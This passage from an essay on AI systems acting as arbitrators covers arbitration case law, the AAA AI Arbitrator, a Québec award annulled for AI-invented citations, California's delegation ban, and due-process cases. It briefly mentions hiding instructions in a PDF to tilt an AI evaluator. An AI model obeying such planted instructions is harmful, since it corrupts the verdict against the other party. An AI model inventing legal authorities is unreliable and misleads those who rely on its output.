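Five years later, in *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter*, the Court read "exceeded their powers" narrowly. John Sutter, a doctor, claimed that an insurer had underpaid him and many other doctors. Both sides asked the arbitrator to decide whether the contract let Sutter bring a claim for the whole group, and he decided that it did. The insurer objected that the contract gave no such permission. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the only question was whether the arbitrator had "even arguably" interpreted the contract, and that his interpretation stood "however good, bad, or ugly". Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the insurer was bound, because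 it had consented to the arbitrator's authority, but pointed out that the absent doctors had not, so the result might not bind them.

Even bias is hard to prove. Nearly every federal appeals court requires more than an appearance of bias before it will find evident partiality, according to JAMS (2012), a publication of a large American arbitration provider. But failing to disclose an important relationship can be enough, which gives arbitrators a strong incentive to disclose.

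A California case resembles Raz's example of the drunken arbitrator. According to Courthouse News, business partners who lost an arbitration complained that the arbitrator had not told them his prescription painkillers were impairing him. He had allegedly described the drugs as strong enough to "put down a horse". The appeals court called this humorous hyperbole and held that the partners had forfeited the complaint anyway. It also relied on his written rulings as evidence that he could follow the testimony and apply the law. There would be no such evidence for an arbitrator who wrote nothing or an automated system that returns only a number.

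English law also gives parties some protection before the verdict. Under section 24 of the Arbitration Act 1996, a court can remove an arbitrator whose circumstances raise justifiable doubts about his impartiality, or who has failed to conduct the case properly. Mr Justice Popplewell considered an application on both grounds in a case that began in 2016.

Another English decision is relevant to a system that has absorbed far more than the parties filed. According to Estates Gazette, an arbitrator heard expert evidence from only one side, because the other did not attend, and then rejected much of it based on his own technical views without warning that he might. The Court of Appeal held that he could use his general expertise without announcing it, but should have mentioned a view that contradicted the evidence and would take the parties by surprise. It upheld his removal and the cancellation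 of his award. An AI system could do the same to the subcontractor if something in its training data leads it to treat 400 hours as implausible for this kind of work, and if it returns only a figure, the subcontractor won't find out.

### Verdicts without reasons

Arbitration decisions have often been binding without an explanation. In *United Steelworkers v. Enterprise Wheel & Car Corp.* (1960), a company had fired workers who walked out in protest at a colleague's dismissal. An arbitrator reduced the punishment to a ten-day suspension and ordered the company to reinstate the workers with back pay. His written opinion left it unclear whether he had relied on the labour agreement, as he should have, or on legislation outside it. The Supreme Court enforced the main part of the award, holding that arbitrators owe courts no reasons and that ambiguity in an opinion is not enough to defeat an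 award. Justice William Douglas observed that rejecting awards for ambiguity might lead arbitrators to play safe by writing no opinions.

Other legal systems start from the opposite rule but let the parties opt out. Article 31(2) of the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template that many countries have copied into their arbitration statutes, requires an award to state its reasons unless the parties have agreed otherwise or the award merely records a settlement. Section 52 of the English Act of 1996 has nearly the same rule, but under section 69, parties who agree to do without reasons also give up any appeal on a point of law. They can still challenge the award for lack of jurisdiction or serious irregularity, grounds that a court can often examine without knowing the arbitrator's reasons.

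English courts have gone further still with expert valuation, in which two people agree that a surveyor or an accountant will set a price. The valuer doesn't act as an arbitrator and usually needs no hearing. In *Campbell v Edwards* (1976), a landlord and a tenant had agreed that a surveyor would set the price the landlord paid to take back a lease. The surveyors put the figure at £10,000 and gave no reasons. The landlord later obtained other valuations of £3,500 and £1,250. The Court of Appeal held him to the first figure because he had agreed to accept it. Lord Denning made an exception for fraud and collusion, and thought a valuation that showed its calculations might fail if they were visibly wrong, but this one showed none.

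In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services*, which the same court decided in 1989, the price of a company's shares depended on its sales, and the parties had appointed accountants to settle any disagreement about the amount of sales. The accountants certified a figure without giving reasons, and the sellers argued that the accountants must have misunderstood which transactions counted as sales. The court upheld the figure. It would not have done so if the accountants had valued the wrong number of shares, or shares in the wrong company, because then they would not have done what the parties asked. The judges in *Bouygues*, the English case about the miscalculated building payment, drew their distinction between a wrong answer and a wrong question from this line of cases.

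A valuer can thus make her verdict harder to challenge by explaining less. The parties in both cases got the quick price they wanted, even if this result seems perverse. Under English law they could also sue a valuer for negligence, which Lord Denning treated as the proper remedy for a bad valuation. A software provider may have excluded that liability in its standard terms, so the building companies should check the terms before relying on being able to sue.

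Horton (2024) argues in *Forced Robot Arbitration* that an AI system's inability to explain itself might disqualify it as a court but would "hardly raise an eyebrow" in American arbitration, which is already private and often produces unreasoned awards. He is right about the practice, but it supports the use of AI less than it seems to. Parties who accept an unreasoned award from a retired construction lawyer know a good deal about her. They can look up her career and ask who else appoints her, and may have watched her question witnesses for two days. She must disclose her connections to either side, and if she takes a bribe she may go to prison. Little of this carries over to a language model, so the parties need substitutes for it.

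Evans also points out that people can bind themselves by contract to procedures that are not arbitration, such as following an oracle or tossing a coin. Either agreement would create a contractual obligation, although he thinks a court could not confirm the result as an award under the federal Act. Even if an AI system can't produce such an award, the contractor might still have to pay under the contract.

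### What a hidden tilt costs

An evaluator has a tilt if it favours one side for reasons unrelated to the merits. The size of a tolerable tilt depends on what the parties gain by using the evaluator. Suppose that the AI route saves the subcontractor 4,000 dollars in fees and preparation, compared with a human arbitrator. Let *s* be the saving, *V* the amount in dispute, and *d* the reduction in the subcontractor's chance of winning when it chooses the AI route. Its expected benefit from that choice is

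*s* − *dV*

which falls to zero when *d* = *s*/*V* = 4,000/40,000 = 0.10.

A hidden tilt of 10 percentage points therefore cancels the whole saving. If the subcontractor would win half the time before a human, its expected award is 20,000 dollars. With a 40 percent chance before the system, its expected award is 16,000 dollars, and the 4,000 dollar loss equals what it saved in costs. On a 400,000 dollar claim, a one-point tilt would cancel the same saving.

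The human arbitrator may be biased too. She might favor main contractors because they can hire her again. If her bias towards them is 6 points and the system's is 8, the subcontractor loses only 2 points by choosing the system. So the subcontractor shouldn't reject the system just because it has some bias.

Random errors do less harm than a bias of the same size toward one side. If an evaluator rejects good claims as often as it accepts bad ones, the errors cancel and the expected number of wins stays the same. Suppose claimants deserve to win 50 of 100 disputes. If the evaluator rejects five good claims and accepts five bad ones, claimants still win 50.

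However, equal error rates can still hurt one side more than the other. If the claimant deserves to win 80 of the 100 cases, an error rate of one in ten takes away eight deserved wins and adds two undeserved ones, so claimants win 74. A subcontractor with a case that strong would lose 6 percentage points off its chance of winning, or 2,400 dollars on average, even though the evaluator is unbiased. That is less than the 4,000 dollars saved, and the human arbitrator makes errors too. But the side with the better evidence has more reason to ask how accurate the evaluator is.

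Options with the same average result can also differ in risk. A company that would go under without 15,000 dollars by the end of the month may prefer a certain 20,000 to an even chance of 40,000 or nothing, even though both average 20,000.

A tilt that nobody knows about can be a fair gamble. If the system is equally likely to lean 10 points towards subcontractors or 10 points towards main contractors, and neither company knows which, neither expects to lose from it. This changes once one of them finds out. A main contractor with 1,000 disputes of this size a year could compare its results under different systems and choose the one that favours it. A 10-point tilt would then be worth 4 million dollars a year to the contractor, while each subcontractor, seeing only one verdict, could not tell the tilt from bad luck.

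### Conditions for consenting to an opaque system

The companies can consent to the system without knowing how it reasons, as long as they know that they won't be shown its reasoning and what else they will be unable to check. Parties who agree to an unreasoned award under the Model Law know what they are giving up. But a contractor who signs a clause about "AI-assisted resolution" may not realize that the provider withholds the chain of thought, or that no person can change the result. Both companies should also have the same information. If the contractor has used this system in 200 earlier disputes, the subcontractor needs to see the results of those disputes.

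Publishing results can backfire with human arbitrators, though. Zvika Neeman and Alon Klement show in a theoretical model that an arbitrator whose record is public may deliberately decide a case wrongly because the correct decision would make her look biased. After four rulings in a row for contractors, she may feel some pressure to find for the next subcontractor. A fixed AI model without access to its own record can't adjust its rulings this way, but its provider may well face similar pressure when deciding which version to sell next.

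Each side must also be able to afford to refuse. In the invented case, refusing costs the subcontractor 4,000 dollars, because it can still take the claim to a human arbitrator. If human arbitration cost 45,000 dollars, refusing would in practice mean dropping the claim. The subcontractor might still sensibly sign, since it could prefer a doubtful verdict to none, but its signature would then be only weak evidence that it accepted the evaluator's mistakes.

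Courts uphold wrong answers to the right question, so the loser's protection depends mostly on how the agreement defines the question. The definition matters more when the system gives no reasons. A bare award of 27,000 dollars could mean that the system accepted 270 hours at the contract rate, or that it accepted all 400 hours and then reduced the price for fairness, which nobody asked it to consider. If the companies required a separate finding on each criterion in the rubric, they could see whether the system had stayed within its task, though not how it had reached each finding.

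Finally, the evaluator must stay the same after the companies sign, and neither company must be able to alter it. A provider may replace its model overnight, which would be like a named arbitrator sending a colleague in her place. The agreement should therefore fix the version and the instructions, and let either company withdraw if the provider can no longer supply them. It should also forbid both companies to manipulate the system, for example by hiding an instruction in a PDF to favour whoever filed it. The companies should treat this as they would an attempt to bribe an arbitrator.

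### Clauses that nobody negotiated

Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby!*, argue that an AI system can serve as an arbitrator if both parties agree, and that arbitration is a good place to try such systems because the parties can define their own standards of fairness. The argument is convincing when the parties are two companies that have read the terms and could refuse them, but most people who agree to arbitration in the United States don't do so under those conditions. Horton cites a 2019 study that found arbitration clauses in 81 percent of Fortune 100 firms' consumer contracts, and a 2017 estimate that such clauses covered 60 million non-union workers.

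Suppose a phone customer disputes a $400 bill and discovers that clause 23 of her contract sends every dispute she could ever have with the company to an AI system. She didn't know about the clause or what the system conceals. The clause also lets the company change the system's provider by giving notice, and other phone companies may use similar terms. Her agreement fails all the conditions. A court might enforce it anyway, since the Supreme Court requires lower courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, but that legal position gives her little reason to accept the verdict as the settled answer to what she owes.

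The phone company, by contrast, chose the system, studied the results and wrote the clause, so it has little reason to complain when it loses. One fair solution is to bind only the side that really consented. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against banks and insurers, already works this way. Its final decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still go to court.

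A small company can be in much the same position as the phone customer. If the contractor had put the AI clause in its standard subcontract two years earlier, and the subcontractor had needed the work, the subcontractor's consent would have been worth less than it is now. One advantage of agreeing early is that companies that don't yet know who will be claiming from whom have less reason to choose a system that favours claimants, though a main contractor usually knows that it will be the one paying.

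### Can anyone consent to what they cannot assess?

Even in a negotiated contract, someone could object that the companies don't know what they are agreeing to. Raz's theory lends this objection some support. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticizes the theory on the basis of Raz's requirement that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate before they are justified in following it. But if anything like this requirement is correct, the contractor would need both an excellent evaluator and some way to find out that it was excellent.

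Taken strictly, the objection rules out too much. Nobody can inspect a human arbitrator's brain, and people consent to surgery without understanding anaesthesia, but they know something about the risks. Someone who agrees to settle a dispute by tossing a coin knows that the chance is one half. Consent to an opaque evaluator requires similar knowledge of the odds, and the objection is strongest when that knowledge is missing. If nobody has tested the system on building disputes, the tilt could be 2 points or 30, and the companies can't tell which. Agreement on those terms may still create a debt, but it gives little reason to think that the verdict reflects the email, the contract and the timesheets.

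The companies need to know less about the system if they limit how much they can lose. Parties to American arbitrations sometimes sign a high-low agreement, which sets a minimum and a maximum payment whatever the arbitrator decides. With a minimum of 10,000 dollars and a maximum of 30,000, only 20,000 dollars would depend on the verdict, and a tilt of 20 percentage points would be needed to cancel the 4,000 dollar saving. Even if the system always ruled against subcontractors, this one would receive 10,000 dollars. If a human arbitrator working within the same limits would give the subcontractor an even chance, the worst possible system would leave it 10,000 dollars worse off on average, or 6,000 after the saving. The subcontractor can calculate this without knowing anything about the model.

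If the full 40,000 dollars is to depend on the verdict, the subcontractor needs evidence that the tilt against it is smaller than 10 points. The provider hasn't offered any, so the subcontractor doesn't sign the agreement and asks how the system has performed on other construction claims.

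## Choosing an AI system as arbitrator

While the subcontractor waits for the provider's track record, its lawyer suggests the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator instead. The service opened to construction disputes in November 2025, and a human arbitrator signs the award. The signature makes a court more likely to enforce it. But if the software produced most of the reasoning, the losing party may argue that the arbitrator never really decided the case. A Québec court annulled an award for roughly that reason in April 2026.

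### From upload to signature

Both companies would have to opt in. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), they would consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision" for the human arbitrator to validate and finalize. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) points out that a standard clause choosing the association's rules does not give that consent. The companies would therefore need a new agreement. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.

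The subcontractor would upload its exhibits and legal authorities, and the software would write descriptions of them that the subcontractor could edit. The contractor would file its response the same way, and further replies might follow. The association would then assign a human arbitrator, and either company could object to that arbitrator.

Next, the software summarizes the case, with a timeline, each side's position and the key issues. Both companies can then comment, which is their last chance to correct the software. If the summary states that the site manager "approved" the extra work when he emailed only "fine by me if the price covers it", the contractor should object at once, because every later step builds on that summary.

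The arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, then edits the list of issues. The software analyses each issue, she comments on the analysis, and the software drafts an award, which she revises as needed and signs. The companies can check the summaries, which is why the American Arbitration Association describes the platform as "not a black box". But they never see the analysis or the draft, so they can't check how the software assessed the case or tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged.

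The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would like to know in each case whether human review confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. Even a yearly total would help. If arbitrators changed the result in 2 of 200 cases, either the AI's drafts are very good or the review is weak, and a buyer would want to find out which.

The association built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI business of the consultancy McKinsey. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), the developers trained it on past construction awards, then refined it with examples that experts had labelled. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, the lawyer Omer Er warns that such a system might suppress legal arguments that do not appear in its training data. The training data includes more than 1,500 awards, but far fewer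 would resemble any one party's case. If one in ten concerned unordered extra work, the system would have learned from about 150 of them, and perhaps only a few dozen would depend on the wording of an email.

### Savings, case numbers and trust

The association advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 percent and a result 20 to 25 percent sooner than in a traditional documents-only arbitration. Further down the same page, it gives the cost saving as "35% or greater". Akin Gump reports a more optimistic projection from the association, that a case that would usually take 60 to 75 days should need only 30 to 45. That would cut the time by 40 to 50 percent, about twice the advertised reduction. The figures may come from different trials or cover different stages of a case, but a company planning its cash flow can't rely on both.

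As of March 2026, the service had not issued its first award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both parties must agree to use it. The figures published by early 2026 therefore could not come from finished cases. A shortage of disputes was not the reason, since parties filed 580,000 cases of all kinds with the American Arbitration Association in 2025, according to its *The World's Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions*. The association's page still describes the savings as "early results" and does not give the number of decided cases with them.

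The subcontractor expected to save 4,000 dollars by avoiding a human arbitrator, and it can at least check the advertised saving against that estimate. If the advertised percentages apply to one party's costs, it would save that much only if an ordinary documents-only case cost it between about 8,900 and 11,400 dollars. If its lawyer would handle the ordinary case for 6,000 dollars, the saving is at most 2,700 dollars, and a hidden bias against it of less than 7 percentage points would cancel that saving.

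The service may not accept the claim. In May 2026 it took claims only up to 25,000 dollars, according to the National Law Review. The association has since opened the service to commercial cases, and the companies would have to ask for the current limit. The association also plans to extend the service to disputes between health insurers and medical providers, and later to multi-party and cross-border cases.

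In March 2026 the association announced a companion product, the Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI Arbitrator's logic to one party's documents and returns a confidential, non-binding result. Quinn Emanuel reports that the association hopes trying the simulator at low stakes will ease doubts about the AI Arbitrator. But the simulator could also let one company privately learn something about the evaluator that the other doesn't know. A subcontractor could, for example, rewrite its claim five times and find a version that wins. The companies should either both use the simulator and exchange the results, or agree that neither will.

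Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* predicts that sophisticated users with many similar disputes may also run pilots and track fees, award quality and later challenges. This would add to the advantage a main contractor already has over a subcontractor with one case.

Surveys suggest that people in arbitration are fairly comfortable with AI as an assistant. In the 2025 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case, 91 percent of respondents expected to use AI for research and data analysis, and 77 percent thought it appropriate for arbitrators to use it to calculate damages. Evans, who cites these figures, also reports that the survey found significant scepticism about AI's reliability in resolving disputes. Support for using AI to calculate damages does not show what respondents think of software that decides questions such as whether an email was an order.

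A more recent study, the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. The title implies that using AI increased their trust, but it is equally possible that people who already trusted AI were the first to use it. The association also has a product to sell, which gives it a commercial interest in promoting trust in AI.

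### When no human signs

The provider's original one-page agreement did not include a human arbitrator. Suppose the companies had signed it, the system had awarded the subcontractor 40,000 dollars, and the contractor had refused to pay. If the result counted as an arbitration award, the subcontractor could ask a court to confirm it. If it were binding only as a contract, the subcontractor would have to sue for the money. The contractor could then raise contract defences, for example that the provider had misdescribed the system, and the lawsuit might well take longer than the arbitration.

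Legal scholars disagree about which of these it would be. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce agreements to settle a dispute "by arbitration" but never defines the word. Szalai (2024), in *Stranger Disputes*, concludes from the Act's history, values, policy and text that it covers AI arbitrators and that their awards should be binding and final. According to Evans's summary, he argues in part that merchants' organizations drafted the Act to make settling disputes more efficient, and that AI would serve that aim. Szalai would still keep AI arbitrators out of consumer and workplace disputes. Broyde and Mei also think the Act permits AI arbitrators, and they add that arguments about whether an AI is a person distract from how well it does the job.

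Horton reads the same Act the other way. He argues that in 1925 "arbitration" meant a process conducted by a person, so federal law doesn't oblige courts to enforce an agreement to use anything else, and each state can decide for itself. Evans also relies on the 1925 meaning, citing *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), in which the Supreme Court gave the Act's terms the ordinary meaning they had when Congress passed it. He adds that the grounds for setting aside an award, such as corruption, partiality and misconduct, make sense only for human beings. Unlike Horton, he wants Congress to settle the matter, with rules on informed consent, explanations, bias testing and court review.

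One reply is that software can have equivalents of these faults, with bias in its training in place of partiality and a processing failure in place of misconduct. Evans answers that a robot that chops and heats food might pass for a chef, but that deciding whether someone acted reasonably or in good faith requires understanding, which a machine only simulates. This seems the weaker part of his argument, because two companies may not care whether the system understands good faith if it applies the concept as accurately as a construction lawyer.

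His point about the grounds for review is harder to answer, although it applies to only some of them. Parties could still commit fraud, and a system could still exceed its powers by deciding a question the parties did not submit. But nobody can bribe a program, and it has no business relationships to disclose. The Act would therefore protect a party who loses before an AI arbitrator less than one who loses before a person, and Congress probably did not mean for courts to enforce both kinds of award equally readily.

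The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, notes that the Act basically tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, but she considers enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award. That is reason enough for the subcontractor to want a human signature, because it would gain little from winning a fast verdict if it then had to fund a test case to enforce it.

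Enforcement abroad is riskier still. Most countries have joined the New York Convention, a treaty under which their courts enforce foreign awards, but Akin Gump warns that the loser could argue that an AI system's award was not "made by arbitrators", as the treaty requires. Some countries also require an arbitrator to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, for example, imposes this rule in domestic arbitration, and an organization named as arbitrator in a contract may only arrange the proceedings. In countries with such a rule, an award that an AI system effectively decided may violate public policy even if a human signs it, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

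The same article mentions an argument that no one should be able to object to the tribunal's composition if the agreement expressly named an AI arbitrator. This is persuasive as far as the parties' own choice goes, but less so against a rule that arbitrators must be natural persons, because parties usually can't contract out of public policy.

### Arbitrators who use AI without telling anyone

Most arbitration bodies tell human arbitrators not to hand their decisions to AI. The Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center's guidelines, which Mondaq quotes, forbid arbitrators from delegating "any part of their personal mandate", and bodies in London, Vienna and Stockholm have issued similar guidance. The American Arbitration Association's guidance also prohibits arbitrators from delegating their reasoned judgment. Such guidance matters most when one party suspects that an arbitrator has ignored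 it.

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant accused an arbitrator of exceeding his authority by combining claims without consent and by using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 without ruling on the accusation, because the case raised no question of federal law and the amount in dispute did not meet the $75,000 threshold for suits between citizens of different states. The $40,000 claim would not meet it either, so any fight between the building companies over an award would probably take place in a state court. The choice of state therefore matters more than they might expect.

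The Québec Superior Court decided such a case on 22 April 2026. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a care provider, Osman, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments from a public health authority. Its contract required written notice of a disagreement within 90 days, but ARIHQ, the association representing Osman, gave notice nearly three years after the authority had refused to pay. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. According to Gowling WLG, however, none of the sources he cited was sound. Three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award did not exist, and a labour tribunal decision was real but did not support his point.

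The court rejected Osman and ARIHQ's argument that the 90-day limit was illegal, because an error of law is no basis for annulment and the limit was valid anyway. It accepted their argument that the arbitrator had handed part of his decision to AI. Article 646(3) of Québec's Code of Civil Procedure allows a court to annul an award if the applicable arbitration procedure was not observed. The authority objected that the article doesn't mention AI. The court held that an arbitrator must decide personally because the parties chose him, because he owes them his own reasons, and because his deliberations are secret.

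A breach of procedure was not enough by itself to annul the award, so the court asked whether the breach was serious enough to undermine the integrity of the process, and then how it might have affected the award. A court may acknowledge a breach and still let the award stand if the breach could not reasonably have changed the outcome. Here the invented authorities were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, so the court annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

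Yet the judgment upheld the 90-day limit, which was the arbitrator's main conclusion, so a new arbitrator could easily dismiss the claim again, this time citing real cases. The annulment was still worthwhile, because the arbitrator had been asked to work through the law himself, and an answer that happened to be defensible did not show that he had. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the case as apparently the first in which a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award.

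If the citations had been real, Osman would have had little evidence that the arbitrator had used AI at all, a difficulty with the ruling that Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises. Even if the arbitrator had admitted it, Wolters Kluwer concludes that using AI to draft would not in itself have justified annulment, provided he had checked the authorities independently. So although the test is meant to catch delegation, in practice it mostly catches carelessness, and an arbitrator who delegates everything to a good system is much safer from challenge than one who delegates as much to a bad one.

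If the parties had agreed to AI assistance and the award's citations had been real, the court's argument from the choice of arbitrator would be much weaker, since the parties would have chosen a person working with a particular tool. The arbitrator would also have followed the agreed procedure. A Québec court would probably uphold such an award if the arbitrator had reached her own view and could defend the reasons. An agreement to AI drafting would be much less likely to save the award that the court actually annulled, because nobody agrees to have a case decided on invented law. If there were no human arbitrator, the objection would be to the tribunal itself. The judgment gives little support to an AI tribunal, because the court doubted that AI could exercise discretion or take human values into account in new situations.

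Courts have been more lenient about human ghostwriters. In the *Yukos* litigation, Russia complained that a tribunal's assistant had done the tribunal's work. The Hague Court of Appeal assumed that he had contributed significantly to drafting parts of the awards but rejected the challenge because nobody had shown that he took part in the decision itself. The Québec court, by contrast, treated writing the reasons as part of the arbitrator's personal duty. The Dutch view would be more favorable to using the AI Arbitrator, although software that recommends who should win does more than help with drafting.

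An American court might have upheld the Québec award too. Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to set aside an award. The case for setting one aside is stronger when the award has no genuine support at all, but the loser would still have to fit that case into one of the federal Act's narrow grounds.

### California's ban on delegation

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026), the law bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to a generative AI tool. It also bars them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment.

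The building companies could easily accept the second rule. If the arbitrator received advice from the software that 400 hours was too many, and nothing in the file supported that, she would have to disclose the advice before using it, and the subcontractor could respond with its own evidence.

The ban on delegation is harder to reconcile with a service like the AI Arbitrator. A person reviews the software's analysis, can reject its draft and takes responsibility for the award. Evans considers the service acceptable under federal law for these reasons, but he would think differently of an arbitrator who only looked for obvious errors or lacked the time to do more. However, the software analyses the issues and proposes who should win, and it is hard to argue that this is not part of the decision-making process. In its own rules, the association calls the result a "preliminary decision". Because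 the ban covers "any part" of the process, the service may breach it even though a person makes the final choice.

Mayer Brown leaves open whether the service's safeguards will satisfy legislatures and courts that insist on a human decision. A court could reasonably uphold an award if the arbitrator had formed her own view from the documents and then used the draft to check it. A challenge to the award would be much stronger if she had started from the draft and found nothing to change. The companies can't count on their consent to save the award, because the bill's author says the ban is meant to ensure that decisions are "made by people, not algorithms".

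Federal law may override the ban. Supreme Court precedents stop states from interfering with "fundamental attributes of arbitration". While the bill was pending, Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration risked conflicting with those precedents. A party defending its award could argue that the freedom to choose a procedure is one of these attributes. California could answer that it is regulating how arbitrators behave, as states already do through ethical rules, and that parties remain free to arbitrate.

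On Horton's reading of the federal Act, arbitration requires a person, so the Act doesn't protect fully automated arbitration and a state may ban it. A state has less freedom to restrict a human arbitrator who uses AI, because she is still conducting an arbitration. California's ban applies to arbitrators who delegate, and read literally it doesn't cover a contract that names no arbitrator. The ban could therefore cause more trouble for a cautious service that keeps a human arbitrator than for a fully automated one.

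Permission to go further has come mostly from institutions and courts rather than legislatures. The American Arbitration Association is extending its service while California restricts delegation. Horton recounts that a court in Hangzhou, China, used an AI system called Xiaozhi in a 2019 lending dispute, and that the system questioned the parties, analysed the evidence and ruled within thirty minutes. The European Union's AI Act permits AI systems that help to apply the law to the facts in alternative dispute resolution, but can classify them as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, accuracy, logging and human oversight.

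### An agreement for the 40,000 dollar claim

The companies decide to combine the two offers. They will keep the provider's software, on the disclosure terms they already negotiated, and appoint a construction lawyer to decide the case and sign the award. She charges 1,500 dollars, which they split. The subcontractor's expected saving falls from 4,000 to 3,250 dollars, and a tilt of about 8 percentage points would now cancel it, down from 10. In return, the subcontractor gets an award that a court is much more likely to enforce, and a person who may notice if the software misreads the email.

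Their draft agreement has these terms:

1. The arbitrator decides whether the contractor ordered the extra work, whether the original price already covered it, and how many hours the timesheets support. She awards those hours at 100 dollars each, or nothing, and makes no adjustment for fairness.
2. The software may summarize the file, analyse the issues and draft the award. The arbitrator first reads the contract, emails and timesheets herself, and records a provisional answer to each question before she opens the software's analysis.
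3. She opens and checks every authority and document that the award cites. She uses nothing from outside the file unless both companies have had five days to comment on it.
4. The provider uses the model version and instructions named in the agreement and keeps the companies' documents confidential. It stores the analysis, the draft and her provisional answers with the process record. Only a court hearing a challenge to the award may open them.
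5. Each company discloses any earlier case or simulation in which it has used this software. Neither hides instructions in its documents or runs the case privately.
6. Either company may ask the arbitrator to correct an arithmetical slip or a misread figure within ten days of the award.
7. The seat of the arbitration, which determines whose courts hear a challenge, is a named state that both lawyers have checked for restrictions on AI.
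8. If a court sets the award aside because of the software's role, a different arbitrator decides the case without it. Time limits for the claim stop running from the day the companies sign.

The second and fourth terms matter most if the loser claims that the arbitrator rubber-stamped the draft. Her provisional answers would show whether she had a view of her own, and the stored draft would show what she changed. The record stays sealed unless someone brings a challenge, because a Québec-style court might worry about the secrecy of her deliberations. A clause alone cannot fix the weaknesses of human reviewers, and an arbitrator could still write her provisional answers carelessly.

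The seventh term may add to the cost. If the building is in California and both companies are based there, naming Nevada as the seat might not prevent a California court from applying its own law, and a lawyer's opinion on this could use up much of the saving. For a claim of this size, it might then be cheaper for the arbitrator to work without the draft award and use the software only for the timeline and the arithmetic.

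Under the last term, the contractor gives up any benefit from the claim expiring while the companies argue about the software. Without this term, a subcontractor that won an award in six weeks and lost it two years later might be too late to bring the claim again.

The agreement still has one blank because the companies haven't decided whether the full 40,000 dollars should depend on the award or whether to set a minimum and a maximum payment. They are undecided because the provider still hasn't shown how often its software gets construction claims right.

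## Judging verdicts imposed on people who did not agree to them

The draft agreement binds only the two building companies, but a verdict under it could hurt someone who never signed. Suppose the software compares the timesheets with the site photographs and concludes that 130 of the 400 hours were never worked, and that the subcontractor's crew leader invented them. The arbitrator agrees and awards 27,000 dollars. The crew leader never agreed to settle the dispute this way, and nobody asked her about the timesheets, but her employer now has an award based on the finding that she was dishonest.

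### What has to take the place of consent

Pupils, benefit claimants and defendants are often in the crew leader's position, because a school, an agency or a court chooses the evaluator for them. The US Constitution requires public bodies to provide due process before taking away a person's liberty or property. *AI's growing due process problem* (Rane, 2025) describes the core of due process as notice, an opportunity to be heard and a neutral decision-maker. Private employers generally have no such constitutional duty, but the crew leader needs the same three things from her employer.

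She needs to hear the accusation before her employer acts on it, with reasons specific enough to answer. She also needs a real chance to answer, and someone who can change the finding if she is right. Any one of these helps her little without the others. If the only reason given in the award is that the timesheets are "unreliable", she can do little at a hearing except insist that they aren't. But she can explain where her crew was if the reason is that they logged nine hours on 14 March, when the photographs show an empty site.

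*K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), an Idaho case that Rane discusses, is an example of bad notice. A state agency used a statistical tool to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and its letters made it very hard for them to work out why their budgets had fallen. The agency called the details a trade secret, but the court rejected that argument. It emerged that the agency had built the tool on 733 records after discarding more than half of its data. The agency itself estimated that the tool gave 15 percent of people an inadequate budget.

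Rane concludes that current AI can't guarantee due process and so should not make decisions that require it. The Idaho case supports a narrower conclusion, because that tool ran in a spreadsheet and disclosing it was enough to expose its faults. Her argument is stronger for large neural networks, where disclosing one might not reveal why a person's budget fell.

### Houston: a score nobody could check

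From 2011, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers by the growth in their students' test scores. A software company, SAS, compared each teacher's students with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. A small change in the standard error could therefore change a teacher's rating. If a teacher's students fell 4 points short of the average, reducing the standard error from 2.02 to 1.98 would move the result from −1.98 to −2.02 and put the teacher in the lowest category.

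Houston's school district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal court considered whether they could challenge their scores. SAS, the company that calculated the scores, kept its method secret even from the district, and the district never checked the results. The teachers' own expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

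The district also refused to recalculate a score when someone found a mistake in it. It would have had to recalculate every teacher's score, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' ratings. Judge Stephen Smith was troubled that cost took priority over accuracy, and more troubled by what he called the system's "house-of-cards fragility". Since each score depended on all the others, a teacher could not confirm her own without everyone's data.

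The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. The controllers could question the laboratory's director, but they could not have the samples retested because they had been destroyed. An appeals court found that unfair, and the judge thought the teachers were in a similar position. He did not order SAS to reveal its method. He wrote that if a public body can't give people a fair hearing while keeping an algorithm secret, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact.

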